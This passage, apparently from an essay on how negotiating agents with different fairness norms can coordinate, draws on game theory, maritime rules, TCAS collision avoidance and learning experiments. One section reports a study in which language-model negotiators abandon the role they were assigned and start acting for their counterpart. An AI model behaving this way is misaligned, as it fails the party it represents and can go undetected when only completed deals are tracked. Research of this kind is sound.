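They also tested the agents in the asymmetric coin game. In the table below, the rows show the norms available to the agent in one role, and the columns show those available to the agent in the other. The scores again run from 0 for disagreement to 1 for the best result by one of the two standards.

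| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both norms | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two flexible agents scored 0.91, about as well as two fixed agents with the same norm. The only pairing that failed badly was a fixed utilitarian in the first seat with a fixed inequity-averse agent in the second. Making the utilitarian flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91, while making its partner flexible raised it only to 0.69. Part of this gap comes from the norm the pair ends up with, since two fixed utilitarians scored 0.82 and two fixed inequity-averse agents scored 0.95. With the seats swapped, the fixed agents already scored 0.92, so flexibility could improve the score very little.

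These 2021 results show that flexible agents do better than fixed ones, but not that random switching does better than deterministic switching, because Stastny and colleagues report only uniform redraws. The argument for switching at random rather than copying the other agent's norm relies on the arithmetic and on later tests without rival fairness norms, such as those in which Mu and colleagues paired their randomising agent (Hedge) with a copy of itself.

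The agents also had advantages that negotiators may lack. They knew each other's rewards, and their developers had chosen a short list of norms and written the switching rule by hand. Stastny and colleagues propose training agents that can discuss which principles to use, for example by comparing the axioms behind different bargaining solutions.

### Planning for the delay

Stastny and colleagues describe amTFT(W) as a more general version of a method for agents with identical interests. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999) starts from a difficulty in planning. An agent deciding whether to enter a situation needs to know what it is worth, but if several agents must coordinate there, its worth depends on how soon they succeed.

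Boutilier's solution is to include the state of the coordination mechanism in the agent's description of the world. The agent then applies value iteration, a standard method that calculates the long-run value of each state from the values of the states it can lead to. In the running example with fair coins, the mechanism has two states, matched and mismatched. For player 1, being matched is worth an average of 3 per round forever, or 3/0.04 = 75 in total. The value of being mismatched, *V*, must satisfy

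*V* = 0.96 × (½ × 75 + ½ × *V*),

which gives about 69.2, equivalent to 2.77 per round. Suppose player 1 could instead leave and earn a safe 2.9 per round elsewhere. A planner that took agreement for granted would value the negotiation at 3 and stay. One that assumed the mismatch would last forever would value it at 0 and leave for almost anything. Boutilier's planner would leave for 2.9 but not for 2.5. It can also avoid a situation that is likely to cause miscoordination before it arises.

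### Keeping an agreement once it is found

Random switching has to stop once the norms match. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, work out the best way to play repeated coordination games when players have identical preferences but don't know how their partner will choose among several equally good equilibria. The players use past play as a precedent to reach and maintain agreement.

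Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain the strategies for players who have no common labels for their options. With two options, each player tosses a fair coin every round until they match. With three, each picks at random in the first round, and if they miss, both choose the option neither picked. They are then certain to match by the second round, and take 1⅔ rounds on average, fewer than players with only two options.

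A third norm solves the mirroring problem from the deterministic case. If one agent has tried norm X and the other norm Y, their records are the same except that X and Y are swapped. Norm Z has the same place in both records, so identical deterministic rules can lead both agents to Z. For example, an agent that began with the utilitarian norm and one that began with the egalitarian norm could both move to the Nash norm, provided that both recognise only these three norms.

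No such option exists when there are only two. According to *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021), players take longer on average to coordinate in "choice matching" games than in any other two-player games in which they win or lose together, even when both use the best possible strategy.

Goyal and Janssen object that players can't work out from one match what to do next. Haller and Crawford allow them either to repeat the actions that matched or to alternate between the two matching pairs. Both plans keep the players coordinated, but only if they choose the same plan. If player 1 repeats and player 2 alternates, they miss in the next round. With two options, players who share a plan match in the second round with probability ¾, counting the cases where they missed in the first round and choose at random again. If their plans differ, the probability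 is ¼. If each player picks a plan at random, the overall probability is ½, the same as if they ignored the first round.

An agent running amTFT(W) avoids this problem by keeping its welfare function until it detects a disagreement. But an agent from another developer might regard the first deal as its partner's turn and expect the second to be its own. A precedent therefore helps only agents that share a higher-order norm about how to use it.

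The agents also need to agree on what counts as repeating an action. Goyal and Janssen adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In their version, two people's words for the available actions agree until a certain date and then differ. Each sticks to what they call "the same action", they fail to match, and each accuses the other of changing. In bargaining, two agents might divide a gain of $100 into $70 and $30, then face a gain of $200. If one repeats the dollar amount and the other the percentage, both can sincerely say that they followed the precedent.

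### When each side wants its own norm to win

A player with no preference between the norms has no reason to choose one with higher probability than the other. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) extends the theory to symmetric games in which each player prefers a different agreement. As before, the players randomise until their first match, which distinguishes one player from the other, and then follow a convention. Under the "bourgeois" convention, the player who got its preferred agreement in the first match keeps getting it. Under an "egalitarian" convention, the other player gets its preferred agreement in later rounds, so that their payoffs even out.

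The convention affects how the players behave before they match. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, each player gets 3 from its favourite agreement and 2 from the other. The table shows the equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, for a discount factor of 0.96.

| After the first match | Chance that each insists on its favourite | Chance of a match per round | Average round of the first match | Average payoff per round |
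|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps its favourite | 93% | 14% | 7.3 | 1.99 |
| They take turns | 53% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.40 |

If the players keep whichever outcome they first match on, both hold out for so long that each expects slightly less than the 2 it would get by agreeing to the other's favourite at the start. If they take turns after the first match instead, they have much less to gain from holding out, and they earn close to the 2.5 they would get by taking turns from the first round.

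*Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) shows that greater patience doesn't solve the problem. Patient players mind each round of delay less, but they also hold out longer for a permanent advantage. When players use the same odds in every round before the first match, no symmetric equilibrium comes close to an efficient but unequal division, however patient they are. To get efficient results, they have to expect roughly equal payoffs.

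In Bhaskar's infinitely repeated game, the best convention is unique if the discount factor is at most one half. Above one half, infinitely many conventions equalise the payoffs, so the players again have to coordinate on one. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that people will settle on the simplest, strict turn-taking.

They tested this with students at Caltech, who played anonymously over computers. In the two-player sessions, a pair earned nothing unless one asked for the high payoff and the other for the low one, such as 30 points and 10. After their first success, pairs coordinated in 93 percent of the remaining rounds, and 81 percent of pairs took turns perfectly for the rest of the match. Before the first success, the students asked for the high payoff between 49 and 73 percent of the time, depending on the session. The matching formula then gives a chance of success between 40 and 50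 percent per round, so the students' conflicting interests slowed them only a little.

Cigler and Faltings extend Bhaskar's approach to many agents sharing many identical resources in *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*. For any convention the agents plan to follow afterwards, there is an equilibrium in which they all start with the same randomized strategy.

Turn-taking would also remove most of the reason to hold out in the running example. If the players alternate between B and S, they average about 3 and 1.5, whichever comes first. But the Nash norm selects these payoffs, and neither player started with that norm. The students only wanted points, so they could take turns without giving up a principle. A convinced utilitarian would see every round of S as a waste of one unit, and a convinced egalitarian would see every round of B as unfair. They could settle their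 dispute by taking turns only if both accepted a compromise between their norms.

### When agents can't see that they match

Random switching works because the agents draw again after a failed deal and stop once a deal succeeds. If deals sometimes fail for reasons other than mismatched norms, such as a supplier running out of stock, the agents may abandon norms that already match.

Suppose that matching agents complete a deal 80 percent of the time and that mismatched agents never do. If both agents choose again at random between two norms after every failure, in the long run they will match in 83 percent of rounds and complete deals in 67 percent. A single success proves that their norms match, so agents that keep their norms from then on, even after failures, will eventually complete deals in 80 percent of rounds. Before any success, choosing again after a failure makes more sense. If the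 agents initially thought a match was as likely as not, one failure should lower their estimate to one in six.

In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey studied this problem in the laboratory. Two players each had two platforms and didn't know which pairs were compatible. Compatible platforms always succeeded in some treatments and sometimes failed in others. Participants could set their probability of switching directly, so the experimenters didn't have to infer it from the participants' choices.

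When compatible platforms always succeeded, players who knew they were incompatible chose switching probabilities close to the theoretical prediction. When success was uncertain, players coordinated more slowly and less often. After several failures in a row, they tended to switch even if their platforms were probably compatible. With experience, they made fewer unnecessary switches.

Ballard and Boosey also varied the cost of switching. In theory, a higher cost makes each player more willing to let the other switch, so both switch less often and, by the matching formula, take longer to match. When success was certain, the participants behaved as predicted. A company whose agent has to renegotiate other contracts every time it changes its norm would have a similar reason to let the other side switch.

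After a double concession, agents that see only their own payoffs have no reason to redraw, so they also need to see each other's claims. Kuzmics and colleagues found that seeing the other players' actions helps even after a success. In their three-player games, groups that saw only their own payoffs coordinated in 34 percent of the rounds after their first success, compared with 68 percent for groups that then also saw each other's actions. Kuzmics and colleagues also point out that if players learn nothing until the game ends, identical players can never break the symmetry, because they can't find out during play whether they have matched.

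### When there is only one round

Agents that meet only once can't try again, so if each switches norms independently with the same probability, they lose the deal at least half the time. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* describes a set of noisy coordination games that players can solve with shared randomness but not with independent randomness.

Agents that can exchange messages before committing could treat each exchange as a trial round. They would name norms provisionally, toss coins to decide whether to switch whenever the norms differed, and sign only after a match. Ten rounds of tosses would take almost no time and leave a risk of failure below one in a thousand.

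This depends on both agents tossing fair coins. Kuzmics and colleagues recount a 1987 result by the economist Joseph Farrell on self-interested players who talk before a single round of Bach or Stravinsky. In the best equilibrium, a player gets its way the first time it names its favourite while the other names the less attractive option. Both players therefore keep naming their favourite with high probability, and no number of rounds of talk makes agreement certain.

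## Deciding in advance who adapts

Random switching takes time because neither agent knows which of them should change. If their developers, or the market they trade in, settle this beforehand, one agent keeps its norm and the other conforms. In the running example, if the shipping firm's agent adapts, the two agree on B from the second round on, as they do when only player 2 copies. A longer list of norms doesn't slow them down as it does agents that redraw at random, because the adapting agent only has to find its partner's norm. If the partner announces its norm at the start, they agree in the first round too.

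A single choice may not reveal the norm behind it. The two contracts each have a Nash product of 4, so when they are the only options, an agent that names B may be a utilitarian or a Nash agent breaking a tie. Its partner can match it by naming B in either case. But if a shared coin toss became available later, the utilitarian would still choose B and the Nash agent would choose the coin, so a partner that had guessed the wrong norm would fail to match.

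A role asymmetry is a difference between the parties that both recognise and that settles which of them adapts. Both must be able to see the difference, draw the same conclusion from it, and keep track of it throughout the negotiation. Ship crews and pilots rely on such differences, and their rulebooks and accident reports document how these conditions can fail.

### Ships that give way and ships that hold course

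When two ships under power are on crossing courses and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way, and the other must keep its course and speed. NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8* (2026), a US government navigation guide, prints these international regulations alongside the variants for American inland waters. The duty to hold course matters as much as the duty to give way, because a captain who turned aside out of courtesy could steer into the path the other ship had just taken to avoid a collision.

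Each captain can tell which role applies without speaking to the other. At night, a ship shows a red light on its port (left) side and a green one on its starboard side. When two ships are crossing, the one that sees the other's red light must give way, and the one that sees a green light must hold its course. These roles apply only while the ships can see each other. In fog, every ship must travel at a safe speed, and one that hears a fog signal ahead must generally slow to the minimum speed at which it can steer.

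Both captains also have to apply the same rule. On the Great Lakes and certain rivers, a ship crossing a river must keep out of the way of one travelling along it, whichever side the other ship is on. Which ship must give way in the same encounter can therefore depend on the waters they are in.

Ships move during an encounter, so a role based only on their current positions could change halfway through. A ship that starts out overtaking another therefore has to keep clear until it is well past, even if it moves into a position where it would otherwise count as a crossing ship.

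A captain who isn't sure whether his ship is overtaking must assume that it is and give way. If the other captain takes the encounter for a crossing, both ships may give way, but that is probably less dangerous than if neither does. The same default suits agents dividing 100 units, because they still get something if both yield, but not agents choosing between two contracts, because they get nothing if both yield.

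The ship that gives way must act early, change course by enough for the other ship to notice, and avoid a series of small changes. Half steps suited robots that shared the job of avoiding each other equally. When one party does all the adapting, a large first move works better because it lets the other party see that they agree about their roles.

The regulations also cover the case where the ship that should give way does nothing. The other ship may act as soon as this becomes apparent, and must act once the two are so close that the first can't prevent a collision alone. If it acts early when the two are crossing, it should avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, probably because a captain who gives way late will usually turn to starboard, and the ships would then turn towards each other. Ships that meet head-on are in the same position relative to each other, so the same rule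 requires both to turn to starboard.

### Aircraft that compare addresses

At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II, a system that monitors nearby traffic and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Usually one aircraft's system detects the danger first, chooses a direction and transmits its choice, and the other system takes the opposite direction. Sometimes both systems choose to climb at the same moment. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the aircraft with the higher 24-bit transponder address then reverses its instruction to a descent, and the one with the lower address keeps its climb. The software is deterministic, so two identical systems in mirrored positions need a difference of this kind, as Angluin's identical processors did.

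An aircraft's address makes a good role marker because it is unique, both systems can read it, and there is no doubt which of two addresses is higher. The system can still fail if someone else assigns roles too. On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after TCAS first instructed the Boeing to descend. The investigators found that the regulations and procedures for TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory."

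A negotiating agent could face a similar conflict if its developer instructed it to adapt and the marketplace instructed it to hold firm. The partner could not know which instruction the agent would follow, so someone has to decide beforehand which one takes precedence.

An arbitrary marker can also give control to the wrong party. In the version of TCAS that both aircraft carried, only the aircraft with the lower address could start a reversal if the first instructions were failing. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004) examines encounters in which one pilot flies against the system's instruction. An earlier proposal would have made it easier for that pilot's aircraft to start a reversal once it detected the problem. This could help in only half the cases, because in the other half that aircraft would have the higher address and could not start one.

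The revised proposal let the aircraft with the higher address start a reversal if the predicted vertical gap was small enough to indicate a collision. In Chabert's simulations where one pilot disobeyed, the revision lowered the risk of a near collision from 11 to 7 percent of the risk without TCAS in one model of air traffic, and from 19 to 16.8 percent in another. The current version, 7.1, has an exception to the address rule for such encounters. The European Union (2025) requires larger turbine aeroplanes to carry either that version or its successor, ACAS Xa.

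### Buyers, sellers and proposers

Negotiators often already have roles, such as seller and buyer or proposer and responder, and both usually know which role is theirs. But these roles may determine only the order of moves, not whose norm prevails.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent proposes a contract and the shipping firm's agent accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts whatever it is offered, they always agree, because the proposer's choice alone determines the outcome. But if each first adopts the other's norm and judges offers by it, they can still fail to agree. The manufacturer's agent, now an egalitarian, proposes S. The shipping firm's agent, now a utilitarian, rejects S and proposes B, which the manufacturer's agent rejects. So besides taking turns, they need a convention about which norm to use, for example that the responder judges every offer by the proposer's norm.

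The roles of buyer and seller also don't settle which agent should adapt. A developer might think that the seller should, because shops compete to please their customers, or that the buyer should, because shops set prices and customers either accept them or don't buy. If each developer thinks its own agent should adapt, both agents do, and they swap norms. If each thinks the other agent should adapt, neither does. Agents whose developers disagree in this way may never reach a deal, because fixed roles, unlike a coin toss, give the same result every time.

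We can compare this risk with the loss from random switching. In the table, we again use a discount factor of 0.96 and assume that the agents mismatch in the first round and follow their roles from the second.

| How the agents decide who changes | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Both toss fair coins | 8% |
| By a role that all pairs read alike | 4% |
| By a role that 90% of pairs read alike | 14% |
| By the same role, then by fair coins if it fails once | 5% |

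Without a fallback, using a role to decide who adapts works better than flipping fair coins only if more than 96 percent of pairs interpret the role the same way. With coin flips as a fallback, it works at least as well as coin flips alone as long as at least half the pairs interpret the role the same way. The fallback serves the same purpose as the rule that lets a ship stop holding its course when the other ship fails to give way.

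Some negotiators can't use these roles. Two firms forming a joint venture are neither buyer nor seller, and if both submit proposals at the same time, neither is the responder.

### Leaders and followers that learn

In *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* (2001), Michael Littman and Peter Stone studied how to lead a learning program that makes the best reply to whatever its partner does. One of their strategies, Bully, always chooses the action that gives it the highest payoff when the partner makes its best reply. In the running example, Bully chooses B as player 1 and S as player 2. Another strategy, Godfather, aims for an agreement that is better for both sides than no deal, and punishes a partner that doesn't keep to it.

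A Bully gets its way with a copier, but two Bullies both insist and get nothing. Leading therefore works only if the partner follows, and these strategies don't determine which agent should lead.

*Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues, 2023) shows that learners can fail because they lack such roles, even when they share a goal. Two agents choose between two options, and both get a higher reward if they match. Let *g* be the reward for matching minus the reward for not matching. Each agent gradually changes its probability of choosing the first option in the direction that raises the reward. Let *u* and *v* be the two agents' probabilities of choosing that option, minus one half.

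A naive learner treats its partner as fixed. Agent 1's probability then changes at the rate 2*gv*, so it moves towards the option its partner favours. A "look-ahead" learner responds to where it expects a naive partner to be after its next step. If η is the length of that step, the expected position is *v* + 2η*gu*, and agent 1's probability changes at the rate

2*g*(*v* + 2η*gu*) = 2*gv* + 4η*g*²*u*.

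The extra term pushes agent 1 towards the option it already favours, because the agent expects its partner to move towards that option too. If both agents look ahead, the gap between them changes at the rate (4η*g*² − 2*g*) × gap, so it widens if *g* is above 1/(2η). LOLA agents, which also try to steer their partner's learning, can miscoordinate when *g* is above 1/(4η), half that threshold.

For example, let *g* and η both be 1, and let agent 1 choose the first option with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.1. Agent 1 expects agent 2 to move to 0.9, so it becomes even more committed to the first option. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to move to 0.1, so it becomes more committed to the second. They end up in a freeze, always choosing different options. Because a large *g* causes the freeze, it most harms the agents with the most to gain from matching.

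Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that naive learners avoid this outcome however large *g* is. They conclude that naive learners will coordinate from any starting point except the one where both choose at random. But starting points that mirror each other exactly are another exception. If naive learners start at 0.9 and 0.1, they approach each other at the same speed, meet at one half and stay there, matching only half the time. A slight asymmetry between them would be enough to move them away from one half.

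Their remedy, hierarchical learning anticipation, randomly makes one agent the leader and the other the follower. The leader works out how a naive follower would respond and plans its next step accordingly. The follower then takes that planned step into account but doesn't try to influence it. The leader's assumption about how its partner reasons is now correct, and Bighashdel and colleagues prove that the pair avoids miscoordination for any value of *g*. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, both agents end up at the option the leader started with, according to their equations.

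They also simulated a game with three options over 500 runs from random starting points. Matching on the first or third option earned 10, matching on the second earned 2, and combining the first with the third brought a penalty. As the penalty grew, look-ahead and LOLA agents sometimes incurred it, while naive learners increasingly settled for the safe option worth 2. The hierarchical learners earned the highest reward at every level of the penalty.

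These agents had identical interests, and their method relied on access to each other's internal parameters. In later tests by Mu and colleagues, language models coordinated without such access when the software assigned them orders of reasoning one apart. In both studies, neither agent lost anything by being the one to adapt, but bargainers would each have a reason to refuse that role.

### Whether language models stay in role

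An assigned role is useful only if the agent still follows it when the two sides settle the terms. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) tested this by having language models negotiate as customers and sellers. They paired each of 22 customer models with each of 3 sellers and ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars, supply contracts and medical check-ups. Each agent had its own instructions, goals and tools. They looked for "echoing", in which an agent abandons its role and starts to act like its partner. In one conversation, a customer's agent began offering a room package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

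In the three commercial settings, echoing rates ranged from 5 to 70 percent, depending on the model. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8 percent of conversations, compared with 37.7 percent for those that didn't, and more reasoning made no further difference. Telling an agent that it represented only the customer's interests did not eliminate echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a completed deal, about 93 percent of the total, so a company that counted completed deals would not notice it.

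Customer agents lost their role more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this may be because training data emphasises business roles. But the comparison is uneven because they tested far more models as customers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed most often. Echoing was much rarer in the medical conversations, perhaps because the difference in authority is clearer between doctor and patient than between customer and seller.

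The most effective remedy was to make each agent state its role in a separate field every time it replied. This reduced echoing to 9 percent, but the tests covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models and left out the most susceptible model. The software passed each message to the other agent without the role field, so the field probably worked by reminding the agent of its own role. A marketplace could go further by checking the field and rejecting any reply with the wrong role.

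An agent that echoes loses its role, which is different from adopting the other side's norm. A customer's agent that talks like a hotel is no longer acting as the customer's agent, whereas one that adopts the hotel's idea of a fair price may still be bargaining for the customer. But losing the role could cause a norm mismatch. Suppose a buyer's agent starts acting as the seller. If the convention is that buyers adapt, neither agent will adapt, and if the convention is that sellers adapt, both will. In the study, echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so agents could lower this risk by settling whose norm applies in their first few messages and having the software record it. Newer models have replaced most of those studied and may keep their roles better or worse.

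### When the same side always adapts

A role convention can work perfectly and still be unfair. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues this in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), using models of how conventions develop in a population. When people have to do different things to coordinate, a visible category such as gender can determine who does what. Groups that simply learn what works best for them can then arrive at a convention that always favours one category, even if nobody in the model is prejudiced.

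The symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, with its payoffs of 3 and 2, illustrates why such a convention can last.

| Arrangement | Average payoff to the side that leads | Average payoff to the side that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| No roles, one meeting (mixed equilibrium) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fixed roles from the start | 3 | 2 |
| Fair coins until they match, over many rounds | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Rotating roles | 2.5 | 2.5 |

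In a single meeting, the side that adapts does better with fixed roles than with no roles at all, and a member who alone refuses to adapt gets nothing. So no member has a reason to abandon the convention alone, even though the whole side would do better if roles were decided by coin flip or rotation. If the convention is that buyers adapt, consumers could end up in this position, because a household's agent is nearly always the buyer and a hotel's agent nearly always the seller. Two wholesalers that buy from each other would be affected much less.

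It seems fairer to give the adapting role to whichever side loses less by adapting. Ships do something like this, since a ship under power must normally keep clear of one that is sailing or fishing. In the running example, player 1 loses 2 by accepting S instead of B, while player 2 loses only 1 by accepting B instead of S. Under this principle, player 2 therefore adapts, which gives (4, 1), the utilitarian outcome. A convinced egalitarian would object that this principle settles the original dispute in the utilitarian's favour. If we measured the loss as a share of each player's payoff, both would lose half and the principle would not determine who adapts.

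It is more even-handed for the players to take turns adapting. In the running example, this avoids the rounds that coin tosses would waste, but as with any turn-taking between B and S, both players have to accept a compromise between their norms.

Rotation also requires both agents to agree on whose turn it is. If one counts a cancelled deal as a turn and the other doesn't, they will alternate between both adapting and both holding firm. They can avoid this by having whichever agent adapted in their last completed deal lead the next one. Deal size matters too, because an agent that leads on a $100 order and adapts on a $10,000 one gets much less than half the benefit despite having half the turns.

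Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can't take turns in this way, because if each kept its own tally, two agents that were both due to lead could meet. Ranking agents permanently by an identity number, as TCAS does with addresses, would be unfair. Pilots lose little when their aircraft has to reverse, but in a market of 100 agents, the one with the lowest number would lead in every deal and the one with the highest would never lead. A marketplace could instead assign the role separately for each deal, for example by tossing a coin that both agents can see. Each agent would then lead in about half its deals.

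## Shared rules for choosing which norm to follow

Assigned roles determine which of two agents should adapt. The agents don't need roles if both use the same rule for choosing a norm, because each can then follow the norm that the rule selects. The table lists four such rules and their average payoffs in the running example.

| Rule | Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common ranking with the utilitarian norm first | Always B | 4 | 1 |
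| The norm that stands out, if that is equal payoffs | Always S | 2 | 2 |
| A fair coin that both can see | B or S at even odds | 3 | 1.5 |
| Taking turns | B, S, B, S | 3 | 1.5 |

All four keep the players on the Pareto frontier, provided that both apply the same rule in the same way.

### A common ranking of norms

Two of the norm-adaptive agents built by Stastny and colleagues begin with a mismatch if they prefer different norms and each starts with its own. They could avoid this by using the same ranking of norms. Suppose both accept the utilitarian and egalitarian norms. In the first round, they choose B and get (4, 1) if the ranking puts the utilitarian norm first, or choose S and get (2, 2) if it puts the egalitarian norm first. Whoever writes the ranking therefore chooses between these outcomes.

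The agents need the same ranking of norms, such as utilitarian first, then Nash, then egalitarian, but neither has to know in advance which norms the other accepts. Each can start with the highest-ranked norm it accepts. If the two norms differ, the agent with the higher-ranked one switches to the highest-ranked norm it accepts that is at or below its partner's.

| Round | Agent 1 (accepts utilitarian and egalitarian) | Agent 2 (accepts Nash and egalitarian) | Who moves next |
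|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilitarian | Nash | Agent 1 |
| 2 | Egalitarian | Nash | Agent 2 |
| 3 | Egalitarian | Egalitarian | Neither |

Only one agent moves at a time, so they can't swap norms, and they end at the highest-ranked norm that both accept. If they accept no norm in common, the ranking doesn't help. An agent can also gain by hiding a norm it would accept. Suppose the utilitarian norm is ranked first. Player 2 then gets 1 if it admits to accepting both norms and 2 if it pretends to accept only the egalitarian one. But if player 1 pretends at the same time to accept only the utilitarian norm, both get nothing.

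The procedure fails worst when the agents rank the norms differently. Suppose both accept both norms, but player 1 ranks the utilitarian norm first and player 2 ranks the egalitarian norm first. In the first round, each sees its partner using a norm that it ranks lower than its own, so each moves down to that norm and they swap. In the second round, each sees its partner using a norm that it ranks higher, so each waits for the other to move down. Neither switches again, and each keeps the norm the other started with.

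### Norms that stand out

A focal point is an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. In an example from Schelling, two friends who have lost each other in New York City must each guess where the other will go. A focal norm would work the same way, and the agents would need no prior agreement, only a shared sense of what stands out. In the running example, S might stand out because it pays both players the same, or B because it contains the largest payoff. If a different one stands out to each player, they fail to coordinate.

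Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether focal points still work when interests conflict. In an unpaid pilot in Chicago, they asked people to choose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When matching on either building was worth 100 to each player, 90 percent chose Sears, so a random pair would match 82 percent of the time. They then made Sears worth 101 to one player and AT&T worth 101 to the other. Only about 60 percent chose Sears, and the expected match rate fell to 52 percent.

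They then paid people to choose between the labels X and Y, where X was more noticeable. Crawford gives the results in his lecture slides, *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models*.

| If both choose X | If both choose Y | Player 1s who chose X | Player 2s who chose X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
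| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs pushed matching below the 50 percent that two coin tosses would achieve. Most player 1s chose X, which paid player 2 more, and most player 2s chose Y, which paid player 1 more. They made the same mistake as two agents that adopt each other's norms, even though they had never seen each other choose. When the difference was a dollar or more, most people in both roles chose the option that paid them more.

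Crawford and his co-authors explain the reversal with level-*k* reasoning. If a naive player chooses its own favourite with probability 0.52, player 1 at level 1 expects $2.60 from choosing X (0.52 × $5). In the ten-cent game it expects about $2.45 from choosing Y (0.48 × $5.10), so it accommodates. In the dollar game it expects $2.88 from Y, so it insists. Level-2 players do the opposite, and a population with 70 percent at level 1 and 30 percent at level 2 roughly reproduces the unequal rows of the table. The explanation works only if the naive player's probability is between 0.505 and 0.545, a range the researchers derived from these same results. In the running example, each player's favourite pays it twice as much as the alternative, as in the $10 game, so the model predicts that most people would insist.

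Players who thought as a team would have ignored the ten cents and both chosen X. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, treats the players' failure to do so as a puzzle, since any increase in the chance of matching was worth more than the difference in pay. A fairness norm might influence players more than the labels X and Y, which had no moral significance, but a norm that favours one side has the same weakness as a label that does.

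Language models have focal points too, though not always the same ones as people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Asked to pick what a partner would pick, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often reasoned at length and then took the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled, so two agents that saw the list in different orders would choose differently. Models from the same family matched more often, but that does little to help firms that buy agents from different developers.

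The same researchers also tested models in a game with conflicting interests, the Bargaining Table. Two players sit at a board of disks, and each assigns every disk to itself or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, the assigned player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of that value, even if each tried to give the disk to the other. One conspicuous rule is to assign each disk to the nearer player. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like an agent that follows this rule, and in the basic version it averaged 28.5 points while its human partners averaged 32. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged only 18.8, so a developer who checked only its own agent's score would have missed the difference. Distance probably works as a focal rule here because it usually gives each player some of the disks, whereas a focal norm for choosing a single contract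 has to favour one side.

### A coin that both can see

Players can use a public coin toss to treat both sides equally, even when they have only one contract to choose. Before the toss, they agree that heads means B and tails means S. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A random signal determines which action each player should take, and neither can gain by ignoring it while the other follows it. That holds here because a mismatch leaves them with nothing.

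The players must see the same coin toss and agree on what each side means, what the odds are, and that the first toss is final. If one takes heads to mean B and the other takes it to mean S, they never match. Disagreeing about the odds does much less harm. Suppose both see the same random number between 0 and 1. Player 1 chooses B if the number is below 0.6, and player 2 chooses B if it is below 0.5. They choose differently only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so they match 90 percent of the time, with average payoffs of 2.8 and 1.3.

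Agents can make a public coin without a trusted third party. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, suggests that each agent toss its own fair coin and combine the results, for example by choosing B if the coins match and S if they differ. The combined toss is fair if at least one coin is fair and the tosses are independent. But an agent that saw its partner's coin first could report whichever result it needed, so both agents must commit to their results before either reveals one.

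A fair coin yields the same average payoffs as turn-taking, so both players have to accept the same compromise between their norms.

### Why private coins can't always replace a public one

Agents that meet only once can't keep tossing private coins until the results match. They could instead both apply the same clear test to the facts, but *Buridan's ass in coordination games* explains why that can also fail.

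Suppose both agents choose the contract with the larger total unless it costs the worse-off firm more than $10,000. Each estimates that cost separately, to within $100. If the true cost is exactly $10,000, each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the cutoff, so the agents choose different contracts half the time. They would still differ half the time at that cost if each drew its own cutoff at random from a range around $10,000.

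The essay proves a general version for two players with identical interests. Each player gets 1 if both choose X, *u* if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. They can plan together before they learn anything about *u*, but afterwards each sees only its own slightly inaccurate reading of *u* and chooses independently. Let *q* be the probability that player 1 chooses Y for a given true value of *u*. A tiny change in *u* barely changes the readings player 1 is likely to see, so *q* changes without jumps. Three cases cover every possible plan.

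- If *q* is above ½ when *u* is 0, the players earn at most ½ there, when they could have earned 1.
- If *q* is below ½ when *u* is 2, they earn at most 1.5 there, when they could have earned 2.
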